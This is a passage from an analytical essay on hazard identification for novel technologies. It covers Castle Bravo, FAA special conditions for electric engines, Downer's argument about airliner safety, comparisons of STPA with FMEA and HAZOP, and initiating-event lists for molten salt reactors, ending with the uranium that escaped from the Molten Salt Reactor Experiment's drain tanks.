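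Other accounts differ on the details. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the expected yield at five to six megatons. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about physics experiments that might cause a disaster, puts it at five and describes the reaction differently, but also attributes the error to a model that left out lithium-7. It adds that the same assumptions led to an underestimate for a second bomb in the series, Castle Romeo, which produced 11 megatons, triple its predicted yield.

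This looks like a strong example for premise 3. Nielsen calls the reaction a deadly possibility "latent in nature" that outstanding scientists failed to anticipate. However, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in the official history, *Castle Bravo*, that the staff running the test had asked the designers for the largest yield they thought possible. The answer came 11 days before the explosion and allowed for about 15 megatons, although the designers did not expect so much. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, assumed an even higher limit when deciding how far away aircraft should stay, and his caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

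So the scientists overlooked a reaction but had still allowed for an explosion of about that size. They could do this because the reaction increased the bomb's yield, which they were already trying to predict. Engineers can leave a wide margin on such a quantity without knowing everything that might increase it. The makers of refrigerators could not have done the same for damage to the ozone layer, because they were not trying to predict it.

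The bomb's worst effect on people was fallout, which overexposed about 665 residents of nearby atolls to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even if the bomb had not exceeded its planned yield by 9 megatons, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud do not depend strongly on the size of the explosion. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of similar size. The planners knew about fallout and had specifically discussed Rongelap, one of the atolls, but they judged it too far away for fallout to reach. The comparison of the clouds is fairly strong evidence, though one might discount the history's defense of the planners a little because Kunkle worked at the laboratory that designed the bomb. If their argument is right, much of the harm came from misjudging a known hazard, as with the 787.

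Scientists in the same field have also checked for a hazard with no precedent. Nielsen notes that in 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. Nobody had ever set off such an explosion, so they had no accidents to consult and had to work from physics. They correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite. This shows that people can sometimes think of an unprecedented hazard before they build the thing that might cause it, though one success does not show that the method is reliable.

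### How regulators decide that a list is too short

The FAA routinely handles novel designs. Its safety standards for aircraft engines date back to 1965 and were written for engines that burn fuel. When a "novel or unusual" feature makes the existing standards inadequate, the agency writes extra rules for that model, called special conditions, intended to make it as safe as the ordinary rules would.

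In March 2026 the FAA issued special conditions for the ZA601, an electric engine made by ZeroAvia. The engine is part of a hydrogen fuel cell system that ZeroAvia plans to fit first to the Cessna Caravan, a small utility plane, according to AIN's *FAA Finalizes Special Conditions for ZeroAvia's Electric Engine* (2026). Its operating principle is new for an aircraft engine, and the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) amount to a first hazard catalog for it.

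Much of the old list still applies to an electric engine, which can catch fire, throw out debris or lose control of its thrust. The existing rules on materials, cooling and mountings also still apply. Other rules make little sense for it. For example, turbine rules deal with birds and hail entering the air inlet, but this engine has no inlet duct, so the FAA wrote a more general rule about taking in foreign matter. New entries include arc faults, which are discharges between high-voltage conductors that can set the insulation on fire, and rotors that spin too fast, which can also happen in a turbine but for very different reasons.

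To write the list, the FAA used a 2018 ASTM International standard for electric propulsion, its own earlier conditions for magniX's electric engines, and information about ZeroAvia's design. It also used experience with quite different engines. The turbine rules treat a complete loss of power as a minor event, but the FAA declined to assume this for the ZA601 because the record of small single-engine planes shows that losing power can be much more dangerous.

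As with the 787, the kinds of failure carried over from earlier designs better than the failure rates did. The FAA already had guidance on how often an engine's control system may fail, but the failures and rates in it did not account for electric engines. The agency therefore wrote conditions that allow for developing new criteria.

"Novel" in these documents is partly a legal label. The rules for Textron's jets, issued on the same day, cover rechargeable lithium batteries in the emergency lighting and describe them as novel or unusual, more than a decade after the 787's fires. The FAA had already published the substance of these rules several times and received no substantive comments. The batteries count as novel because the standing regulation has not been updated to cover them. The number of special conditions is therefore a poor guide to how many designs have unknown hazards.

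Lists written for one novel design can also be used for the next. In January 2026 the FAA amended special conditions written for one model of Safran electric engine to cover the US100 series.

This procedure depends on someone recognizing a feature as new and asking the right questions about it. The FAA set nine special conditions for the 787's batteries, one of which required a design that ruled out thermal runaway. It nevertheless approved a test program that never drove a cell into runaway to see whether it would spread to the others. ZeroAvia's engine will need operating experience to show what is missing from its list, and this may come slowly. AIN cites a January 2026 report that the company had cut about half of its roughly 300 staff after a disappointing funding round.

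### Downer's argument about airliners

John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, doubts that regulators can establish the safety of a very reliable machine by any procedure of this kind. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) starts from the very demanding targets that airliners are expected to meet. Boeing's analysis of the 787, for example, allowed less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

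Nobody can show this by testing, because 95 percent confidence would require 1,000 airplanes to fly around the clock for more than 300 years without such a failure. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from tests of parts and models of how the parts work together. The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions hold, for example that a test resembles real use, or that a backup system will not fail for the same reason as the main one. The nail test shows how such an assumption can be wrong.

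Airliners really are about as reliable as calculated. Downer attributes this to how slowly manufacturers change their designs. Large numbers of similar airplanes fly for decades, investigators study the accidents, and manufacturers build the corrections into the next model. Engineers can then judge a new airliner mostly by the record of earlier ones, although people credit the calculations. Nuclear reactors are few and varied and have no comparable record, so Downer thinks similar calculations about them deserve much less trust. Downer's later book, *Rational Accidents*, concludes that the practices behind airliner safety carry over to other technologies much less well than people suppose.

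Engineers can be wrong about even a familiar airliner in ways that only an accident reveals. In 1988 part of the roof of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 tore off in flight, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and let the air out safely. They had not allowed for many tiny cracks at neighboring rivets joining up. Downer calls such events epistemic accidents, because they come from reasonable but false beliefs, and expects more of them in highly innovative systems.

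If Downer is right, premise 3 is too cautious, because even a modest change could make the record of earlier designs insufficient evidence that a new one is safe. The most serious objection is that airliners have changed greatly over the decades while fatal accidents per flight kept falling. Jets replaced propellers, computers replaced the cables between the pilot and the control surfaces, and carbon fiber replaced much of the aluminum. The 787 was new in many respects at once, but it flew for more than 13 years before its first fatal crash, in June 2025.

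Downer could reply that the boldest steps did lead to deaths. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954 because of metal fatigue. The supersonic Concorde had one fatal crash in roughly 90,000 flights, a far worse rate than that of ordinary jets. By contrast, manufacturers had used carbon fiber in tails and other parts for decades before Boeing built a whole fuselage from it. The reply is fair, but one Concorde crash is very little evidence, and "slowly" is loosely defined, since almost any change that turned out well can be described as gradual afterward.

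The objection seems to refute the idea that a design has to change slowly to be safe. It does not affect Downer's point about proof, because the FAA approved the 787 in 2011, before anyone had its 13 years of safe flying as evidence.

Few artifacts have to meet an airliner's standard, however. The owners of a new kind of chemical plant would need about 140 plant-years without a major accident, or 14 plants running for ten years, to show with 95 percent confidence that such a plant has no more than one every 46 years, the rate in Taylor's study. That is slow and expensive but possible. Designs whose first accident would be intolerable can't be tested this way, and Downer's argument applies to them in full.

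## How STPA looks for hazards without a list of past failures

Premise 4 is that nothing else can replace hazard catalogs in time. The main reply is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed in the early 2000s. Analysts start with the outcomes they want to avoid and ask which commands in the system could cause them. They can do this from a design on paper, without operating experience. Engineers use STPA widely in aviation, defense and car making.

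### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that older hazard analysis methods treat accidents as chains of failures, in which a part breaks or a person slips, something else fails as a result, and a loss follows. Engineers who think this way prevent accidents with stronger parts, backups and barriers. Leveson accepts that many accidents still happen like this but thinks a growing number do not, largely because computers now control so many machines. Software does not wear out, but it can cause an accident by doing exactly what its designers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

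The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced a false signal, and the software apparently treated it as a landing and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface. Engineers knew that the sensors produced such signals, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements, so every part met its specification even though the spacecraft crashed.

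In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the reactor's catalyst pellets and were warming it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the pellets and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. According to Leveson, no safety device failed before the reactor burst. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect its hot spots, and the operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat.

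Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A system stays safe as long as its controllers keep it within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure. A controller can be a person, a program or a company's management. It gives commands based on its picture of the system's current state, which feedback keeps up to date. Control can fail because a part breaks, but also because the picture is wrong, the feedback is late or missing, or two sensible commands conflict.

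This view of accidents helps with hazards whose first cause nobody has foreseen. Everyone at Moerdijk believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. An analyst who shared the mistaken belief could still have asked what would happen to the pressure if the line to the flare closed, and discovered that the plant could trap its own gas. But the belief would have made the problem seem less urgent, and Shell's engineers might not have acted on it.

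### How FMEA and HAZOP work

In an FMEA, analysts start with the parts and work upward. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that brakes automatically to avoid a collision. The part is the brake actuator, the failure mode is that the driver cannot take over the braking, the cause is a software defect and the effect is a possible crash. The analyst scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores, here 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125. According to *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), analysts can take hardware failure modes from operating experience and manufacturers' instructions, but the method gives no guidance on finding others. FMEA therefore fits the argument that effect-checking depends on a hazard catalog, since analysts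 without one would struggle to fill in the table.

A HAZOP team uses guide words to come up with deviations, such as reversed flow in a pipe. The team works out the consequences of each one and, if they could include an accident, looks for causes and checks the existing safeguards. HAZOP does not start from a list of past failures either, so it was a problem for premise 4 decades before STPA existed. But a deviation is a departure from what the designers intended. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* that HAZOP assumes the system causes no accidents when it works as intended. At Moerdijk, however, the system that closed the line to the flare was working as intended.

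### The four steps applied to a hydrogen airplane

Project Fresson shows how STPA deals with a partly new design. Cranfield Aerospace Solutions, a British company, is fitting a hydrogen fuel cell and an electric motor to a Britten-Norman Islander, a small propeller plane that has been in service for decades. In *Application Of STPA In Development of a Fuel Cell Propulsion System*, Machado, Tsei and colleagues (2025) describe how the company's engineers analyzed the time the fuel cell needs to increase its power. This delay matters in a go-around, when a pilot breaks off a landing and needs power at once to climb away. European rules require an engine to get from 15 to 95 percent of its rated thrust within five seconds.

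**The first step is to name the losses and hazards.** For an airplane, the losses include deaths and a wrecked aircraft. The engineers named four hazards, each a condition of the whole airplane rather than of any part. During a go-around, the airplane could come too close to the ground or an obstacle, or it could go out of control with only one engine running. After a rejected takeoff, when the pilot brakes on the runway instead of taking off, it could fail to stop in time or swerve toward something. The engineers then turned each hazard into a constraint, such as a maximum time for slowing down.

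The second step is to draw the control structure. The diagram had four controllers: the pilot, an electronic unit that reads the position of the power levers, the fuel cell system and the cockpit display. The pilot moves a lever, the lever unit sends a signal to the fuel cell system, and the display shows the pilot what is happening. Engineers can draw a rough version before they have chosen the parts and add detail later.

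**Step 3: find the unsafe commands.** The analysts ask the same four questions about every command in the diagram. For two of Fresson's commands, the answers were roughly these:

| Could it be dangerous if the controller… | Pilot moves the power lever | Lever unit signals the fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| does not give the command? | The pilot leaves the lever where it is during a go-around | The fuel cell gets no signal |
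| gives the command? | The pilot moves the lever, but not far enough | The unit sends an erratic signal, or one that the pilot did not ask for |
| gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The pilot reacts late, and the airplane loses height or runs out of runway | The signal arrives late |
| stops too soon or continues too long? | The pilot eases off before the airplane is high and fast enough | The signal stops before the fuel cell has reached the necessary power |

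In step 4, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could happen. The lever unit might fail to signal for full power because it misread the lever, its other inputs wrongly showed that the airplane was not in a go-around, or it had lost electricity. The analysts also look for cases where a controller gives the right command but the system does not carry it out properly, such as when a pilot asks for full power and the fuel cell takes too long to supply it.

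Each scenario suggests a remedy, and Machado and colleagues ended up with seven safety requirements. For example, the lever unit must have a power supply that works in emergencies and a way to double-check the lever's position. The display must warn the pilot if the fuel cell's power does not match the lever, so the pilot can shut down the fuel cell and rely on the conventional engine.

On the 787, Boeing's engineers overlooked a requirement similar to the one for an emergency power supply, which may look too obvious to need a special method. Leveson and Thomas recount that the airplane had a system that cleared smoke by moving certain valves. When the battery failed and began to smoke, the unit that powered this system shut down, so the valves could not move. A team using STPA could have asked what would happen if the command to the valves never arrived, without relying on Boeing's mistaken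 estimate of how often the battery's cells would vent.

The Fresson study is also a fairly modest example. None of its four hazards involves hydrogen leaking or catching fire, because the engineers restricted the study to thrust. They already knew about the fuel cell's delay, and the analysis helped them work out what it could lead to. Several of the constraints and unsafe commands still contain "TBD" ("to be determined") where a number should be. The engineers had established that a late signal would be dangerous, but they needed other methods to find out how much delay was safe.

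Machado and colleagues concede that traditional methods could have produced similar requirements, but argue that this would have happened later, when the engineers knew more about the parts and might have had to change the design. If they are right, STPA's advantage here was that it produced the requirements earlier, which matters for the words "in time" in premise 4.

### Where an STPA analysis stops

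STPA, like a hazard catalog, gives engineers a point at which they can justify ending their search. They answer four questions about each command in a diagram, so a diagram with 20 commands leads to 80 questions, and a team that has answered all 80 can document what it checked. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, the handbook presents the four questions as a complete list of the ways a command can be unsafe. This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration.

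The 80 answers cover only the commands in the diagram and the losses that someone thought to name. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very difficult to draw the control structure without a detailed description of the system, and hard to judge whether a finished diagram was complete. Their experience partly undercuts the claim that analysts can start with little more than a concept, although a team that cannot complete its diagram at least learns which parts of the design are still undecided.

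Step 4, in which analysts look for the causes of unsafe commands, has no natural end. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that the number of scenarios depends heavily on how readily the analyst groups similar causes. Heikkilä and colleagues found the handbook's procedure for this step less well defined than for the earlier ones, and suggested that industry-specific checklists, a form of hazard catalog, would help. Analysts can therefore identify unsafe commands without a catalog, but a catalog would still help them work out why a controller might give such commands.

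### A fertilizer plant and a hydrogen fire

The strongest evidence for STPA comes from a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a fertilizer plant, which Leveson describes. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP of the system that removes carbon dioxide from the plant's process gas. The team recommended 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design did not close a seal gas supply valve when a reactor called the methanator shut down, a flaw the HAZOP team had missed.

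A second team then analyzed the same system with STPA. Its members had more than ten years' experience with the method but knew less about the plant than the HAZOP team. They did not know about the fire and worked only from information available before the plant opened. They identified the causes of the fire and the right corrections with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time. STPA's question about commands not given should reveal flaws like the missing command to the valve.

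This is an impressive result, and the researchers were right to hide the fire from the analysts. But the comparison was unfair to HAZOP because they studied a system that had already had an accident its HAZOP had missed, so STPA could not do worse on that accident. The fire also could not reveal any hazards that a HAZOP would catch and STPA would miss. Leveson gives the number of actions that came out of the HAZOP but not the number from STPA, which matters because a long enough list will contain almost anything. The study also does not seem fully independent, since John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, appears to be one of its authors.

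### The Electric Power Research Institute's comparison

In a similar case, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization funded by American power companies, tried several methods on the design of a real nuclear plant. Teikari cites an earlier STPA guide by Leveson and others, which reported that only STPA found the scenario behind an accident that had happened at a plant of that design. Again, the analysts did not know about the accident.

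In November 2014, EPRI representatives compared the strengths of six methods for advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Meeting* (2015), they said that no single method, including STPA, was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several. The four main ones were STPA, two forms of FMEA and event trees, which trace what could follow from an initiating event such as a broken pipe.

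The two reports are compatible, because a method can be the only one to catch a particular accident and still miss other hazards or fail to show which of its findings matter most. STPA has no built-in way to rank scenarios. By contrast, a fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause a failure, and an analyst can use it to estimate the probability of each combination. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes a method that Sandia National Laboratories developed in response to EPRI's findings. Analysts use STPA to find unsafe commands, then add them to a fault tree.

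Williams and Clark tried this on an imaginary but realistic system that supplies water to a reactor's two steam generators. The ordinary fault tree contained 36 combinations of failures that would disable the system, and the combined one contained 256. The increase is less dramatic than it looks, because the system fails only if both generators fail, so the combinations multiply. The figures are consistent with each generator having six ways to fail through broken hardware and STPA adding ten more, since 6 × 6 is 36 and 16 × 16 is 256. Still, 100 of the combinations consisted entirely of unsafe commands, with no broken hardware, and none of these appeared in the ordinary fault tree.

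### Comparisons by people who did not develop the method

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the evaluations comparing STPA with older methods, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Heikkilä and colleagues note that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim.

Sulaman and colleagues had reported a different result online three months before the handbook appeared. They pointed out that STPA's developers had taken part in the earlier favorable comparisons, so they ran their own on the automatic braking system. One of them analyzed the system with STPA, and another, who had not read the first analysis, spent about the same amount of time using FMEA. By their count, 13 hazards appeared in both analyses, 9 only in the STPA analysis and 8 only in the FMEA analysis. The analyst using STPA gave more detailed causes,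 especially for delayed or corrupted signals, but both analysts found many software hazards, which STPA's advocates say the older methods miss.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. The STPA analyst found 13 of the 21 hazards on the FMEA list, or 62 percent. If that analyst found the same share of all the hazards in the system, the 22 on the STPA list imply a total of about 36. The two lists contain 30 different hazards, so about six would be on neither. Each method alone would have missed about 40 percent of the hazards in a fairly simple system, and the two together about a sixth. These estimates are probably low, because hazards that are easy for one analyst to spot tend to be easy for the other.

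A different analyst applied each method, and another pair of analysts might have produced quite different lists. But the result contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods do, because FMEA caught eight hazards that STPA missed.

Heikkilä and colleagues tested STPA against HAZOP on a planned fleet of driverless vehicles that would carry shipping containers around a port, on roads shared with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP, and both teams took about the same time. They found mostly similar scenarios, partly because HAZOP's guide words "early" and "late" lead people to much the same questions as STPA does. The clearest difference was that STPA encouraged its team to consider harm from a system working as designed. The researchers did not count the scenarios, and the teams exchanged some ideas at the beginning, which may have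 made their results more alike.

Koivisto applied STPA to a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The system pumps water into a pool of spent fuel to replace what boils away. The plant's existing risk model drew on an FMEA, which listed 40 failure modes of 27 components, and a separate study of human error, which listed four possible operator mistakes. Koivisto found all of these with STPA.

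The scenarios about people were also more informative. The existing model had one entry, with one probability, for operators who do not realize they need the system or fail to operate it. With STPA, Koivisto described specific ways operators could fail, such as being unable to reach a valve because of flooding or radiation, or following the wrong instructions and connecting the pump to an empty tank. Koivisto nevertheless concluded that STPA offered little benefit for the extra time and was "not the silver bullet".

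Teikari reports a similar outcome at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. An engineer named Song used STPA on a shutdown system that others had already examined with FMEA. He found more hazards and more causes, but none of the additions was particularly significant. For a familiar reactor, this may mean that the earlier analysts had already found the important hazards. It also shows that the number of hazards on a list is a poor measure of its quality.

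### Leveson's answer to the critics

Leveson admits there have been very few scientific comparisons of STPA and HAZOP, but says the published ones tend to be unfair to STPA. The HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams are often new to the method and apply it badly. The systems they analyze are also often very simple, so analysts have little chance to find the complicated interactions that STPA is meant for.

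The independent studies fit this description fairly well. In the comparison on automatic braking, the analyst using FMEA had 20 years of experience in industry, while the one using STPA had 5 years in research. Only one of the three people on the STPA team for the container vehicles had used the method before. The cooling system at Loviisa has no automatic controls, and Koivisto agrees that STPA's strengths might have been clearer on a more complex system.

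Most studies with expert STPA teams have involved the people who developed the method, who may be more inclined to publish successes. Nobody has yet reported a large comparison, designed by outsiders, with expert teams on both sides. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to believe that STPA is about as good as the older methods at finding hazards in general and better at finding flaws in automation. Relative beginners using STPA did about as well as experienced analysts using FMEA and HAZOP, which counts in STPA's favor.

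The two blind tests that involved real accidents deserve more weight than the hazard counts because they show that the analysts found something that mattered. STPA succeeded in both, but two tests are a small sample. If STPA teams caught only 22 percent of the accidents that other methods miss, they would still succeed in both tests about one time in 20. Researchers could get stronger evidence quite cheaply by giving STPA teams the original plans of 20 or 30 systems that later had accidents, along with the plans of some that did not, and counting hits and false alarms.

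Even a perfect score on such a test would tell us little about radically novel designs if the systems tested were like the ones in these studies. Most of the studies looked at new or complicated ways of controlling familiar things. The analysts already knew that hydrogen burns, that a car can skid and that spent fuel melts if its pool boils dry. Project Fresson is newer, but fuel cells are well understood, and the airplane had not yet flown when Machado and colleagues presented their analysis, so they had no operating experience to compare it with. The studies are good evidence that analysts can find unsafe commands without a list of past failures, but nobody in them had to discover that a substance or a physical process was dangerous.

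## What an analyst must already know about a new design

STPA doesn't require a list of past failures, but analysts must still be able to name the losses, describe how the design works well enough to draw it, and understand the physics, chemistry and biology of its surroundings. A team studying a car or a port vehicle already knows all this, so it is easy to overlook how much the method depends on this knowledge.

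An analysis can therefore cover everything in its model and still miss a real hazard. If an STPA diagram omits a pipe, or the team wrongly believes a gas is harmless, the finished table still has every box filled.

### Reactors with liquid fuel

Most power reactors use solid uranium fuel and cool it with water. In a molten salt reactor, the fuel is a hot liquid salt that contains uranium, flows through the core, and also carries the heat out. Designers of these reactors have to list possible accidents with little operating experience to draw on, so their work shows how far analysts can get without a full hazard catalog.

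The list consists of initiating events, each the first departure from normal operation in a sequence that could end in an accident. Designers of water-cooled reactors can start from standard lists, but these fit liquid fuel badly. The worst accident on them is a core melt, and a molten salt reactor's fuel is already liquid in normal operation. Liquid fuel can also stop flowing, a failure that cannot occur with solid fuel. *A methodology for the identification of the postulated initiating events* (Gérardin, Uggenti and colleagues, 2019) describes both problems for the Molten Salt Fast Reactor, a European design that has not been built.

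According to EPRI's *Early Integration of Safety Assessment into Advanced Reactor Design* (2018), most tools for judging nuclear safety grew out of experience with water-cooled reactors, which may limit their use on novel designs. But EPRI concluded that engineers have enough experience with methods not tied to one technology, and particularly recommended the hazard studies that chemical plants use.

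### Master logic diagrams

A master logic diagram starts with the event that engineers want to prevent, such as a release of radioactive material. The analyst splits this event into its direct causes, splits each cause in the same way, and stops at events that need no further division. Those are the initiating events. Here is a short branch for a tank of radioactive salt that has cooled and solidified:

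- Radioactive material leaves the tank
  - through a hole or crack
    - the wall corrodes
    - something hits the tank
  - through a pipe
    - as a liquid: heaters melt the salt while a valve is open
    - as solid particles: a flow of gas picks up dust
    - as a gas: some ingredient of the salt turns into a gas

The upper splits logically cover every possibility. Whatever leaves the tank must go through an opening the designers put there or one they did not, and it must be a liquid, a solid or a gas. The analyst can write these lines without accident records, but writing the last line requires knowing which ingredients can turn into gases at the tank's temperature. An analyst who believes that only a few harmless traces can do so will end the branch there, and the diagram will look finished even if that belief is wrong.

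Gérardin and colleagues took damage to the fuel circuit as their top event and split it by the kind of process involved, such as thermal, chemical or mechanical. They note that the diagram is complete only if every physically possible phenomenon has been considered. Analysts therefore need to know the relevant physics and chemistry already, because the diagram cannot provide that knowledge.

### Functional FMEA

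An ordinary FMEA needs a list of parts, which an early design does not have. In a functional FMEA, analysts list what the plant has to do and ask how it could fail to do each thing. In one chain of functions for the Molten Salt Fast Reactor, generating electricity requires producing heat by fission, which requires keeping enough fuel salt in the core, which requires keeping the core free of leaks. If the core leaks, the chain reaction stops for lack of fuel, and the salt drains into an emergency tank, where it can cool. The analysts recorded the initiating event as a breach at the bottom of the core.

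They used both methods and sorted the results into 13 families, such as loss of fuel flow and loss of electric power. Most events appeared in both analyses. Only the master logic diagram showed that two of the plant's fluids might react with each other, or that a piece of power-generating machinery might fly off and hit the fuel circuit. The functional FMEA gave more detail about the failures, for example that a breach at the top of the core could also break the cooling system in the wall.

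The agreement between the methods is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks because the same team used both. The team would have left any chemical reaction it had never heard of off both lists.

The team's list includes the fuel salt freezing in a large part of the circuit, although nobody had worked out exactly how this could happen. The analysts kept the event to test the limits of the design, which was a useful allowance for what they did not know.

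### What the lists borrowed

Each of the molten salt studies made some use of older lists. Gérardin and colleagues drew on expert judgment and on experience from the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, a small test reactor that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1965 to 1969. They called their list a first attempt and expected later work to add events.

Chisholm, Krahn and colleagues (2018) returned to the Experiment itself in *Application of a Method to Estimate Risk in Advanced Nuclear Reactors*. They carried out a HAZOP of two of its gas systems and examined 73 deviations. They also applied FMEA to the freeze valve, in which a plug of frozen salt holds the fuel up and melts to let it drain. The FMEA produced more than 170 failure modes, which the team checked against standard databases of how components fail.

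The HAZOP showed that cooling water could leak into the charcoal beds that clean the reactor's waste gas, producing corrosive, toxic hydrogen fluoride. The researchers say nobody had identified this scenario before. This is a good result for the method, but the analysts had earlier evidence to work from. By 1995, engineers had found hydrogen fluoride in the same gas system's piping and concluded that water had got in.

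A companion study, *A New Look at Licensing Basis Events* (Chisholm, Flanagan and colleagues, 2018), relied more openly on past work, taking its first list of accidents from hazard reports that the Experiment's designers wrote in the 1960s. It also notes that no exhaustive hazard analysis of the Experiment exists. A later thesis, *Development of a Technology-Inclusive Methodology* (Chisholm, 2020), concluded that systematic hazard studies give a more comprehensive picture than historical research alone. This supports the reply to premise 4, but the thesis compared systematic studies with historical research, not with a complete list of the reactor's hazards.

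The most recent list is for the IMSR400, a commercial design that would generate 195 megawatts of electricity. According to Terrestrial Energy's *Postulated Initiating Events for the IMSR400* (2026), the list's main sources were risk calculations, engineering judgment, lists for similar reactors, and operating experience, including the Experiment's. The company's engineers worked downward from a radioactive release, much as in a master logic diagram. According to an earlier version of the report, Terrestrial Energy's *Postulated Initiating Events for the IMSR400* (2024), neither an early exercise similar to FMEA nor a later FMEA of one cooling system produced any new events.

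The engineers also checked for completeness against the Experiment's 1964 safety report and the results of a 2019 workshop at which Oak Ridge National Laboratory asked experts to suggest initiating events. This kind of check is useful, but it can only reveal events that somebody else thought of.

American and Canadian regulators reviewed an earlier version in U.S. NRC and CNSC's *Joint Report on Terrestrial Energy’s Methodology for Developing a Postulated Initiating Events* (2022). They found the process systematic and logical for such an early design but suggested further events for the list. In May 2026 Terrestrial Energy announced that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had approved the method, but the company had not yet asked for approval of the list.

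### The uranium that left its tanks

The Experiment itself is the best test of these methods, because it developed a serious hazard that its operators had not foreseen. When it shut down in December 1969, they drained the fuel salt into two tanks and let it solidify. The salt contained about 37 kilograms of uranium, mostly uranium-233, which can sustain a chain reaction. Dividing the salt between two tanks kept it safely below the point where a chain reaction could start.

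The operators knew that radiation slowly breaks down the salt and releases fluorine, a highly reactive gas. Warmth makes the fluorine recombine with the salt, so they reheated the tanks every year without melting the contents. *Extended Storage-in-Place of MSRE Fuel Salt and Flush Salt* (Notz, 1985) reviewed this arrangement and warned that fluorine would be a problem for long-term disposal, but it also described the salt as "safely contained" and reported no adverse incidents in 16 years.

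Two years later, workers measured about 5 roentgens an hour in a room next to the tanks, enough for a person to reach today's annual US limit for radiation workers in about an hour. The operators came to suspect the reheating and stopped it after 1989. In 1994 investigators established that uranium had left the tanks through the gas piping. *A Descriptive Model of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment After Shutdown*, by Williams, Del Cul and Toth, estimates that more than 4.4 kilograms escaped, or about 12 percent of the uranium. About 2.6 kilograms of it had collected in a charcoal bed designed to clean waste gas.

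*Molten Salt Reactor Experiment* (Sautman, 1995) gives the suspected explanation. Fluorine combined with the uranium compound in the salt to make uranium hexafluoride, which easily turns into a gas. The yearly heating drove this gas out of the salt, and it solidified when it reached the charcoal. The heating was meant to keep fluorine in the salt, but it had apparently helped to remove the uranium.

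The charcoal bed was a dangerous place for the uranium because it stood in a pit that the operators had filled with water for cooling and shielding. Water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount of uranium sustain a chain reaction. The safety limit for uranium-233 is about 6 kilograms as solid metal surrounded by water, but only 0.55 kilograms if it is evenly mixed with water. Calculations showed that a chain reaction was possible if water got into the bed. Jim Rushton, who led the cleanup, recalled in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Ending the MSRE* that there was "a significant potential for disaster".

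The designers had considered what water might do to the stored uranium. In the 1960s they calculated that flooding the room around the drain tanks would raise the multiplication factor from 0.826 to 0.852, still below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Chisholm and colleagues cite such flooding as an accident that needed no response from the plant's safety systems. The calculation was sound, but it assumed that the uranium would stay in the tanks.

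### Whether the later analyses would have caught it

As carried out, they probably would not have. Gérardin and colleagues considered only a reactor that is producing power, and left shutdown, maintenance and the routine drain tanks for later. The HAZOP of the Experiment did cover the charcoal bed, which belongs to one of the gas systems it examined, but it too was limited to normal operation, and it left out some radioactive sources that would matter mainly during maintenance and decommissioning.

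The IMSR400 list comes closer. In the 2026 report, Terrestrial Energy counts fuel storage as an operating mode, so its engineers have to consider fuel outside the reactor. But the company describes its salts as chemically stable and expects no chemical reactions. In the 2024 version, it excluded slow deterioration from the definition of an initiating event, and the uranium left the Experiment's tanks over years, with no obvious moment when anything went wrong.

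A broader HAZOP might have led analysts to ask where extra material in the charcoal bed could come from. The team that studied the Experiment considered radioactive inventory and reactivity, among other quantities. It would have had to ask that question if it had applied the guide word "more" to the bed's inventory after shutdown.

The operators knew that fluorine could remove uranium from molten salt, because the Experiment had equipment in the same building that treated batches of fuel salt this way. They also knew that radiation was producing fluorine in the stored salt. But *Chemical aspects of the trapping and recovery of uranium hexafluoride and fluorine*, an Oak Ridge conference paper, reports that they did not expect uranium hexafluoride to form in the tanks and escape. Even someone who had connected these facts might have dismissed the possibility. When Williams and colleagues later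 exposed the salt to still fluorine gas below 300 °C, the uranium did not react, although they wanted more tests before ruling out the reaction at the temperatures used for reheating.

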